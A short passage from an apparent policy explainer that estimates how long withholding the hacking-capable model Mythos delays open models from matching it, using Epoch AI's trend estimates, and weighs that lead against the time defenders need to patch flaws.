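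Withholding a model gains more time when the model is further ahead of the trend, and Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead in hacking. If open models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos in May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after its announcement in April 2026. Across the full range of Epoch AI's estimate, the date could be anywhere from January to December 2027. Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap, because competitors can't train a copy on its answers if they can't use it.

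Those months help only if defenders use them. If a software maker needs the full 90 days that Project Zero normally allows for fixing a flaw, a three-month lead would end just as the fix was ready. Attackers could then download a model able to find the same flaw before many hospitals and water companies had installed the fix. A seven-month lead would give these organizations about four more months to install it.
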